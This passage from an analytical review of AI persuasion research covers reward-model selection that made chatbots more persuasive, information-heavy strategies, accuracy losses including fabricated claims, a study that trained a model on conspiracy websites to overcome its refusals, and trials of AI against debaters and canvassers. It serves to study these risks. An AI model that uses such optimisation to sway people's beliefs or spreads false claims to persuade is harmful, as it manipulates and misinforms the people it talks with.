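| Reminder with resources against misinformation | 0.95 |

Offering a free ride did not measurably increase vaccination beyond the plain reminder. Only 50,000 people got the offer, so this comparison is less precise than the others, but the data still make a benefit of more than about 0.2 percentage points unlikely. The experts had good reasons to expect the ride to help, since people who live further from vaccination sites are less likely to get vaccinated, and small obstacles often stop people from following through. But cash rewards, which could have paid for a ride, had already failed to increase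 Covid vaccination.

The experts failed to predict that an attractive idea would not work. The message that did best was an ordinary one that just suggested an appointment. If an optimiser mostly produces surprises like this, it will save money on bad ideas without discovering strange new ways to influence people.

### Forecasts from language models

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 could predict experimental results better than human forecasters. They gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would respond under each condition, and the researchers used the difference between its average answers as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated 0.85 with the measured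 effects, and their accuracy matched or beat that of the human forecasters.

Memorised results don't seem to explain this. In the version later published in *Nature*, the correlation stayed high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated effect sizes. On a second archive, of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, its correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

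*Pooled* is an important word here. Broockman and colleagues found that individual professionals were barely better than chance, but the average of many poor forecasts can be a good one, because their errors partly cancel out. If each forecast correlates $r$ with the truth and any two forecasts correlate $c$ with each other, the average of $k$ forecasts correlates

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

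with the truth. With $r$ at 0.2 and $c$ at 0.1, an average of 100 forecasts reaches 0.61. So GPT-4 could match a panel of experts and still be far better than the one consultant a campaign can afford to hire.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found the same rough tie in an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, and the pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated 0.87. Forecasts from GPT-3.5, one generation older, correlated only 0.07, and GPT-4 is itself now several generations old.

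A forecaster can also achieve a high correlation by predicting which experiments have larger average effects, which is easier than predicting which of several similar messages works best. Suppose the average effects of a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the effects of messages within each experiment have a standard deviation of 1 point. A forecaster who knew only each experiment's average would achieve a correlation of 0.95 across all the messages, but couldn't help anyone choose between the messages in an experiment. GPT-4 did worse on the megastudies, which are closer to the choice an optimiser faces.

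Later work has moved beyond surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, a 2026 review of this research, the system was right about 78% of the time but did less well on complex social issues. The review also describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. An optimiser that tailors messages to different people would need to predict interactions, such as when a message works on older people but not on younger ones.

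Models are currently better at predicting how a crowd will respond on average than how any one person in it will. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

Training a model on people's real responses helps it predict new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. On experiments it hadn't seen, the trained model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36% better than the original model's did.

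Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then use it in place of people for related questions. There is little consensus on what would make this valid. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable, even though their answers sometimes come close to those of real people. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the *Nature* paper, warned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

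### A forecast as the score to optimise

An optimiser can work without that understanding, and despite some of the other faults, because what matters is how well the forecasts rank the candidate messages. Overestimating every effect by the same proportion, for example, doesn't change which message ranks first.

If a model's forecasts correlated 0.35 with the true effects of one campaign's possible ads, they would be as accurate as testing each ad on 100 people in the earlier budget example, which cost $250 per ad. Testing 10,000 ads that way would cost $2.5 million, whereas a model could score 10,000 scripts in an afternoon for very little money.

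The campaign could then use the model to choose the 100 most promising scripts and spend $250,000 testing each on 1,000 people. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner should beat the average ad by about 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 if the campaign had spent the same money testing 100 unfiltered ads. The campaign could also train the model on the results of each test. A platform that runs thousands of tests a year would soon have far more data than the 210 experiments Kolluri and colleagues collected.

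All of this depends on the figure of 0.35, which is an assumption and can't be inferred from the 0.85 for mixed experiments. It would probably fall as the search moved towards messages unlike any that people had tested. That is probably what went wrong with Baidu's headlines. Forecasts can replace most of the human measurement in such a system, but the last round still has to measure human responses.

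### How much a surprise proves

Suppose a campaign tests 12 equally plausible messages. If its consultant predicts no better than chance, the consultant's favourite will be the best message about 8% of the time. If the predictions correlate 0.2 with the true effects, that rises to about 14%. So even in an ordinary split test with no AI involved, the winner usually won't be the consultant's favourite, and about half the time, or slightly less, it will come from the bottom half of the consultant's ranking.

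Strategists often fail to predict which message will win, so an AI finding a winner that none of them would have picked is weak evidence of superhuman insight. They would often also have passed over a winning message that an intern wrote and a survey selected. Surprise is stronger evidence where experts agree with each other and have a good record, as vision researchers seemed to before the altered images.

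A fairer test would compare the winning messages from an optimiser with those from ordinary tests of human-written messages. Experts would rank each winner against the messages it beat, without knowing the results or which set it came from. If they gave the optimiser's winners clearly lower ranks than the human-written winners, that would suggest the optimiser was finding things that people overlook.

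## Trials of AI trained on measured changes of belief

A more ambitious approach than split-testing finished messages is to train an AI on how far thousands of real conversations changed people's minds, then see whether it gets better at changing other people's. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments using this approach with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and later in *Science*. The study comes much closer to testing trevor's claim on real beliefs than the work on simulated audiences or button presses does.

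The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political statements, and produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then chatted with an AI for two to ten turns and rated the statement again. The AI had instructions to argue for the statement without revealing that it was trying to persuade. These persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation and mostly chatted about topics such as cats and dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

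### The optimiser

The first experiment used models with no special training in persuasion. The researchers then used its results to build an optimiser:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They cut every conversation at each turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven examples, each one turn longer than the last.
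3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which read each partial conversation and predicted how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also practised predicting the person's next reply and their opinion of the conversation, to discourage it from simply memorising the data.
4. In new conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The second experiment used 12 candidates and the third used 20.

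This is best-of-n selection, repeated at each turn. It doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so it can only pick from replies that model might have given anyway. It was also fairly cheap. At the $20 an hour that Barnes suggested paying people to talk with an AI, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, those after which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their background and earlier views predicted. Imitation added only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

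One likely reason is that a single person's change of opinion is a very noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was. Many of the "most successful" conversations were probably ordinary ones with people who were easy to persuade or who answered the second set of questions carelessly. A model that imitates them copies the ordinary parts too. The reward model learned from the failures as well as the successes, so it had a better chance of identifying what made a conversation persuasive.

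### What selection gained

Selection worked well for the open models, which are ones that anyone can download and modify. It added 2.32 pp on average to an effect of about 7.3 pp. The table shows the persuasive effect of each model with and without the reward model, leaving out the versions that had also learned to imitate successful conversations:

| Model | Experiment | Without reward model (pp) | With reward model (pp) |
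|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on large commercial models. That is less alarming than it sounds, because a copy of GPT-4o, which the researchers had specially trained through OpenAI's own service, chose each of the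 small model's replies. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would need to choose replies with a reward model built on an open model, which the experiments didn't test.

The reward model added only 0.63 pp on average for frontier models, the researchers' term for models that companies had already trained extensively. It had no measurable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 pp in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. In the selection formula, this corresponds to a smaller $s$, the spread in how well the candidates work.

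This explanation is sensible, but there are others. The reward model may have been worse at judging frontier models' replies, which would mean a smaller $r$. Selection may also have helped the open models mainly by removing their worst replies, such as ones that missed the point, and a better model writes fewer of those. If so, the 2.32 pp gain is better evidence that selection can fix a weak persuader than that it can improve a strong one. But the two most persuasive models in the third experiment gained the most, at 1.27 and 0.98 pp, so it isn't clear that strong models had no room left to improve. These individual gains are imprecise, and GPT-4.5 had gained almost nothing in the second experiment.

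### From 12 candidates to 10,000

The selection formula, in which the gain is $r \times s \times E(n)$, gives a rough idea of what a wider search could add. $E(12)$ is 1.63, so a gain of 2.32 pp implies that $r \times s$ is about 1.42. $E(10{,}000)$ is 3.85, so choosing from 10,000 candidates would give

$$1.42 \times 3.85 \approx 5.5 \text{ pp}$$

That would be an additional 3.2 pp for the open models, but this estimate is probably too high. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a wider search is more likely to pick a reply that the reward model overrates. The candidates also all come from one model answering one message, so 10,000 of them would contain far fewer than 10,000 different ideas.

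The formula also treats the conversation as one choice, but the system made about seven. The gains from those choices can overlap, because someone persuaded in the second turn can't be persuaded again in the sixth. Frontier models also start with a smaller gain, 0.80 pp from 20 candidates, which would grow to only about 1.6 pp with 10,000.

The estimate could be too low, because the researchers assigned each conversation a persuasion strategy at random and the reward model could only choose between replies that followed that strategy. They expect a reward model free to choose between strategies to do better, and the differences between the strategies suggest they are right.

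### Facts did better than psychology

The AI's instructions included one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a strategy from research on persuasion or political debate, and a "mixed" prompt described all six and let the AI choose. A separate check on 1,000 conversations found that the models mostly followed the strategies.

| Prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | Same, third experiment only (pp) | Factual claims per conversation, third experiment |
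|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: combine many kinds of argument | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that others agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen at length, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

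The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 pp on average, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which are well regarded by researchers who study human persuaders, did worse than giving the AI no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them bad strategies for people. An AI may be particularly disadvantaged when it tries to seem like a sympathetic listener. Deep canvassing also spends much of a nine-minute chat on questions, which leaves less time for arguments.

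Tailoring the conversation to the person helped very little. The researchers tried giving the AI people's initial views and reasons, and training the models and the reward model on data that also included age, education, party and other details. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 pp, and no single method added more than 1 pp. This is evidence against the idea that an optimiser would become powerful by finding each person's weakness, at least when it has only a short profile and one conversation. A platform with years of data on someone's behaviour might do better.

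These results are not very counterintuitive, because other researchers had already argued that new information is one of the main things that changes political opinions. Under theories of politically motivated reasoning, though, facts should do badly because people resist evidence that goes against their side. Nobody asked experts to forecast the results, so we can't tell how many would have got them right. The winning strategy also came from the researchers' own list, not from the optimiser.

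### Whether the facts did the persuading

The researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure called *information density*. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The reward model also favoured replies with more claims, which added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. Overall, differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among frontier models.

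The use of more factual claims seems to explain only part of the reward model's gain in persuasion. At 0.30 pp each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 pp, which is only 15% of the 2.32 pp gain. Something else must account for most of the improvement, unless the claims the model selected were unusually persuasive.

The replies chosen by the reward model may have been more persuasive because people learned more from them. When the reward model chose the replies, people's agreement that they had "learned a lot" was 3.3 points higher out of 100. Across the prompts, each extra point on this rating was associated with 0.40 pp more persuasion, so the increase would correspond to about 1.3 pp, or more than half of the gain. Perhaps the selected replies contained more relevant facts or explained them better. But people gave this rating after the conversation, and someone who has just changed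 their mind may be more inclined to say that they learned something.

The evidence that the number of claims causes persuasion is also weaker than the 0.30 figure suggests. The correlation between number of claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 preprint it was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The data are therefore compatible with a nearly perfect relationship or with almost none. The interval is so wide because there were only eight prompts, however many people talked to each. The interval for the 0.30 is much narrower, from 0.23 to 0.38, apparently because that calculation treats the same eight prompts as new data in each new round of conversations.

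The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in persuasion. However, besides raising the number of claims, the information prompt told the AI to lead with its strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, use analogies and answer common misconceptions, any of which could have helped.

The norms prompt fits poorly with the theory that persuasion depends on the number of claims. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people less than the basic prompt did. Its claims were supposed to be about what other people think, so perhaps the kind of fact matters more than the quantity. Each extra claim probably also adds less than the one before. In the same experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. At the average gain per claim,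 these would have increased persuasion by about 5.2 percentage points, but the increase was only 2.8.

A better test would vary only the number of claims. For example, an AI could make the same three arguments with either one or four supporting facts for each. Until someone runs such a test, information density is a plausible but unproven part of the explanation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Another AI model, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated 0.84 with those of the fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate:

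| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, frontier models, third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt instead of others, GPT-4o of March 2025 | +3.5 | −16.2 |
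| Information prompt instead of others, Grok-3 | +2.8 | −28.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training, open models | +1.8 | +5.0 |

The optimiser itself did little damage. The 2.2-point drop among open models is small compared with the rise in fabrication among the prosecutors trained by reinforcement learning. One obvious difference among many is that the prosecutors could change their behaviour to earn more reward, while this optimiser could only choose between replies the model had already written.

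Asking for information harmed accuracy much more. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation, most of them inaccurate. A model probably starts with its most reliable facts, then has to use weaker ones or invent claims when it needs dozens.

The models' false claims don't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The small drop in accuracy makes this a fairly weak test. But across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. These results fit the view that inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of trying to say more.

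This is only partly reassuring, because a score that measures only persuasion doesn't penalise falsehoods, even if they don't help. To estimate the worst case, the researchers selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation should have been most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or about seven, were false or misleading, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

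But a more persuasive model need not be less accurate. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A model that knows more can make more claims while staying accurate. An optimiser could also subtract points for inaccurate claims, as Wei and colleagues did for misaligned strategies, and penalising inaccuracy might reduce persuasion only slightly.

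### Bigger models and lasting effects

Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with 1.59 pp more persuasion. If this trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times more computing power than the largest models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 pp over them. But among the models that companies had trained further using their own methods, the increase was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase in computing power, and could have been zero.

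A model's size is a poor guide to its persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 percentage points further than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the reward model achieved for any frontier model. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from training on users' ratings or from something else. An ordinary update can make a model substantially more persuasive without any sign that the developer was aiming for it.

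The researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points out of roughly 9. That is a lot for one nine-minute conversation, and it is hard to explain as people just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The follow-up also included people who had read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Immediately afterwards, the effect was 8.8 pp for conversation and 6.1 pp for the message. After a month, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 pp. The figures for the message are imprecise, but most of the advantage of conversation seems to have disappeared.

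The follow-up took place before the reward model existed, so nobody knows how much of the 2.32 pp would have lasted a month. A little under 1 pp would be left if it faded at the same rate as the rest, and almost nothing if it faded like the advantage of conversation over a written message. The reward model learned only from opinions that people gave immediately after talking, so nothing in its training favoured replies with lasting effects.

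### Later training on human data

Much of the later research on training persuaders has used simulated audiences. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader trained by reinforcement learning on conversations with a copy of Qwen3-14B.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used human data for training and a human audience for testing. They recruited 835 Americans, who each read short texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and gave their opinion before and after each one. The texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three stages of training:

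1. The researchers first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They did this because the model kept refusing to write persuasive texts, even though someone had already modified it to refuse less.
2. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a collection published by Anthropic.
3. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely, without a separate reward model. The better text in each pair was the one that had changed a reader's opinion more.

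Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion by about 70% compared with the same model after its earlier training on conspiracy websites. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues gained almost nothing from imitation, possibly because their models could already hold a decent conversation. In this study, imitation may only have restored ability that the model lost during the conspiracy training. The study didn't test the model before that training, so we don't know whether it ended up more persuasive than it began.

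Preference optimisation, the stage that made the most direct use of measured changes of belief, produced no detectable further gain. With only about 175 people in each group, the test could have missed a gain up to about four fifths as large as the one from imitation. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

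Dalmiere and colleagues also found that personalised GPT-4 texts meant to persuade changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. In the British experiments, single messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6 to 7 percentage points. Differences in the issues, prompts and measurements could explain the gap, but until someone explains it, the study by Dalmiere and colleagues is weak evidence about what training can achieve. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, which they acknowledge as an oversight.

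### What one round says about many

The British experiments show that the opinions people give straight after a conversation are useful for training AI to persuade. About 56,000 conversations were enough to train a reward model that made weak models clearly more persuasive to new people.

But the researchers did only one round of optimisation. They trained the reward model on conversations with unoptimised models and didn't retrain it on the results. A more determined developer would collect new conversations with the improved system, retrain the reward model on them, and use reinforcement learning to change the model that writes the replies. The developer could then repeat this, perhaps with hundreds of times more data. The formula for choosing among 10,000 candidates doesn't apply to this process, because it assumes every candidate comes from the same unchanged model.

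The experiments were also unlikely to find a strange new strategy. Suppose one reply in 10,000 used a technique nobody had thought of. With 12 candidate replies at each of seven turns, a conversation would include 84 candidates, so the technique would come up in fewer than 1% of conversations. The reward model would then have to give it a high score despite having been trained on hardly any examples of it. Reinforcement learning could make such a reply more common after a few successes, but this system started from the same model every time.

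So we can infer very little from the lack of bizarre strategies here about what intense optimisation would find. The small gain for frontier models is more informative. It suggests that choosing among a good model's replies soon brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that training the model further would do the same. GPT-4o gained 3.5 percentage points between versions, so early 2025 models weren't at a ceiling.

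The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the loop three or four times with a frontier model, testing each version on new people and surveying them again a month later. If the gain shrank towards zero by the third round, that would be good evidence that conversation can't persuade people much more than these models already do. The fear of superhuman persuasion would be much harder to dismiss if each round added another percentage point that lasted.

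## Trials that set AI against human persuaders

The British experiments on training AI to persuade included no human persuaders. A good canvasser might have matched the AI's 12-percentage-point shift in opinion with the same people in the same nine minutes. Finding out requires a trial in which people and AI attempt the same task.

### Early comparisons

Early trials mostly found AI and human persuaders about equally effective. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI did as well as human communicators at changing attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing what people intended to do. Later studies of language models gave mixed results. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes one in which GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than those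 of experts such as political consultants, and another in which Claude 3 Opus did no better than laypeople.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with people, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is almost zero. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may hide real differences. Five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single messages instead of conversations. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that the model, format and topic together explain most of the variation, though three factors can easily fit twelve estimates by chance.

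### A quiz with money at stake

A weakness of many early trials was that the human persuaders had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them and argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

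Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude was better at both helping and misleading. People working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Honest advice raised this to 78.0% when it came from a person and 82.4% when it came from Claude. Misleading advice lowered it to 62.4% when it came from a person and 55.1% when it came from Claude.

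Claude's lead shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument in the same way made almost no difference to how often they followed that person's advice. Perhaps people treat one bad argument from a person as a mistake but start to doubt everything from a source whose messages all sound alike.

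The lead also depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 got 62.6% compliance, compared with 59.3% for the earlier human persuaders on the same types of question. This difference could be due to chance.

The human persuaders were ordinary online workers who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The bonus may have made them try harder, but it couldn't make them skilled at persuasion or fast at typing.

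### Comparisons with advertising

Political campaigns care more about whether AI can beat what they already use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges, conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a campaign ad from an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

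These figures count people who ended up on the persuader's side, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, long enough for at most about 150 spoken words, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 and could answer objections. The result is useful to a campaign that could get voters to talk with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than the person in the video.

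The 2025 *Nature* study of conversations with voters had no human persuaders. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Harris AI moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers compared these effects with those of ads in earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues criticise this comparison because the people and settings were different.

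### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much better human persuaders. The paper, published in June and updated in November, reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The first three experiments followed the pattern of the earlier British ones. Participants rated a policy proposal before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted about something non-political. Participants talked with either a human or an AI persuader, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to use information, which had previously been the most effective strategy.

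The first experiment tested three groups of people:

- Random laypeople from the recruitment site Prolific had no preparation and could earn a £10 bonus.
- Tournament winners were the best of 1,154 Prolific workers, whom the researchers put through four elimination rounds over three weeks.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and practised on real participants.

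The third experiment tested canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The best persuader among the winners, debaters or canvassers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
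| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI led on all ten issues. Among people who began opposed, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up in support, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any human was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's average. However, each debater had only about 20 conversations, so the statistical model pulled each estimate strongly towards the group's average, and the adjusted estimates don't distinguish the best debaters from the worst. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but about 16 would be expected to be by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. It is therefore unlikely that many of the persuaders matched the AI, but one or two exceptional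 ones might have.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead.

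After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their measured effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance, and the true increase was at best about 2.5 points. Their effect was 6.0 points smaller than that of the AI conversations in the same experiment before coaching, and 4.1 points smaller afterwards.

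The same experiment also tested the AI with limits on its speed and message length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to keep its messages short, adjusting the instructions daily until its messages were, on average, close in length to the debaters'. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

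This is the best evidence so far about why AI out-persuades people. The debaters had seen the AI's instructions and sample replies, but they couldn't type 300 words in a second as it could. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it had no detectable advantage over them.

The tie doesn't prove that the AI and the debaters were equally skilled in every way. The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI wrote about 350 words in total, compared with 280 for the debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the debaters made between four and five. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have won. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had some other strength, and a model that normally writes long replies may be bad at short ones.

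The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. A long message may work because it contains more information, or because people don't have time to think of objections to every point. The second would be closer to manipulation, since it relies on people not weighing the arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI, people's ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell roughly half as much. That fits the information explanation, but an overwhelmed reader might also report having learned a lot.

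Writing more helps persuade people, with diminishing returns. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, almost seven times as many as the coached debaters, but its effect on opinions was less than one and a half times as large as theirs.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, instructions to use information cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points but somewhat increased Claude's and Grok's. Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage in the quiz to confident words such as "completely" and "totally". That doesn't explain the later result, because the AI that beat the debaters used such words less often than the human persuaders did.

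Much of the AI's lead had disappeared by September 2026, when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 pp ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

### Asking for money

Getting people to act is a separate test from changing their attitudes, as the British petition study showed. It had no human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI's effects on signing with those in previous petition experiments. The AI's effects were similar to or larger than those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, though the experiments varied widely. The AI increased signing mostly among people who already agreed with the petition, whereas it changed attitudes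 mainly among people who didn't. Campaigners could therefore use it to mobilise supporters even if it changed nobody's mind.

The fourth experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' series directly compared AI with professional canvassers. The researchers recruited 18 from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. People talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in the petition study.

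Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The ratio between the average donations was smaller, because people in the control group also donated. The threefold figure is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, which would make Claude's between about two and eleven times as large. The gap of 14.7p is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

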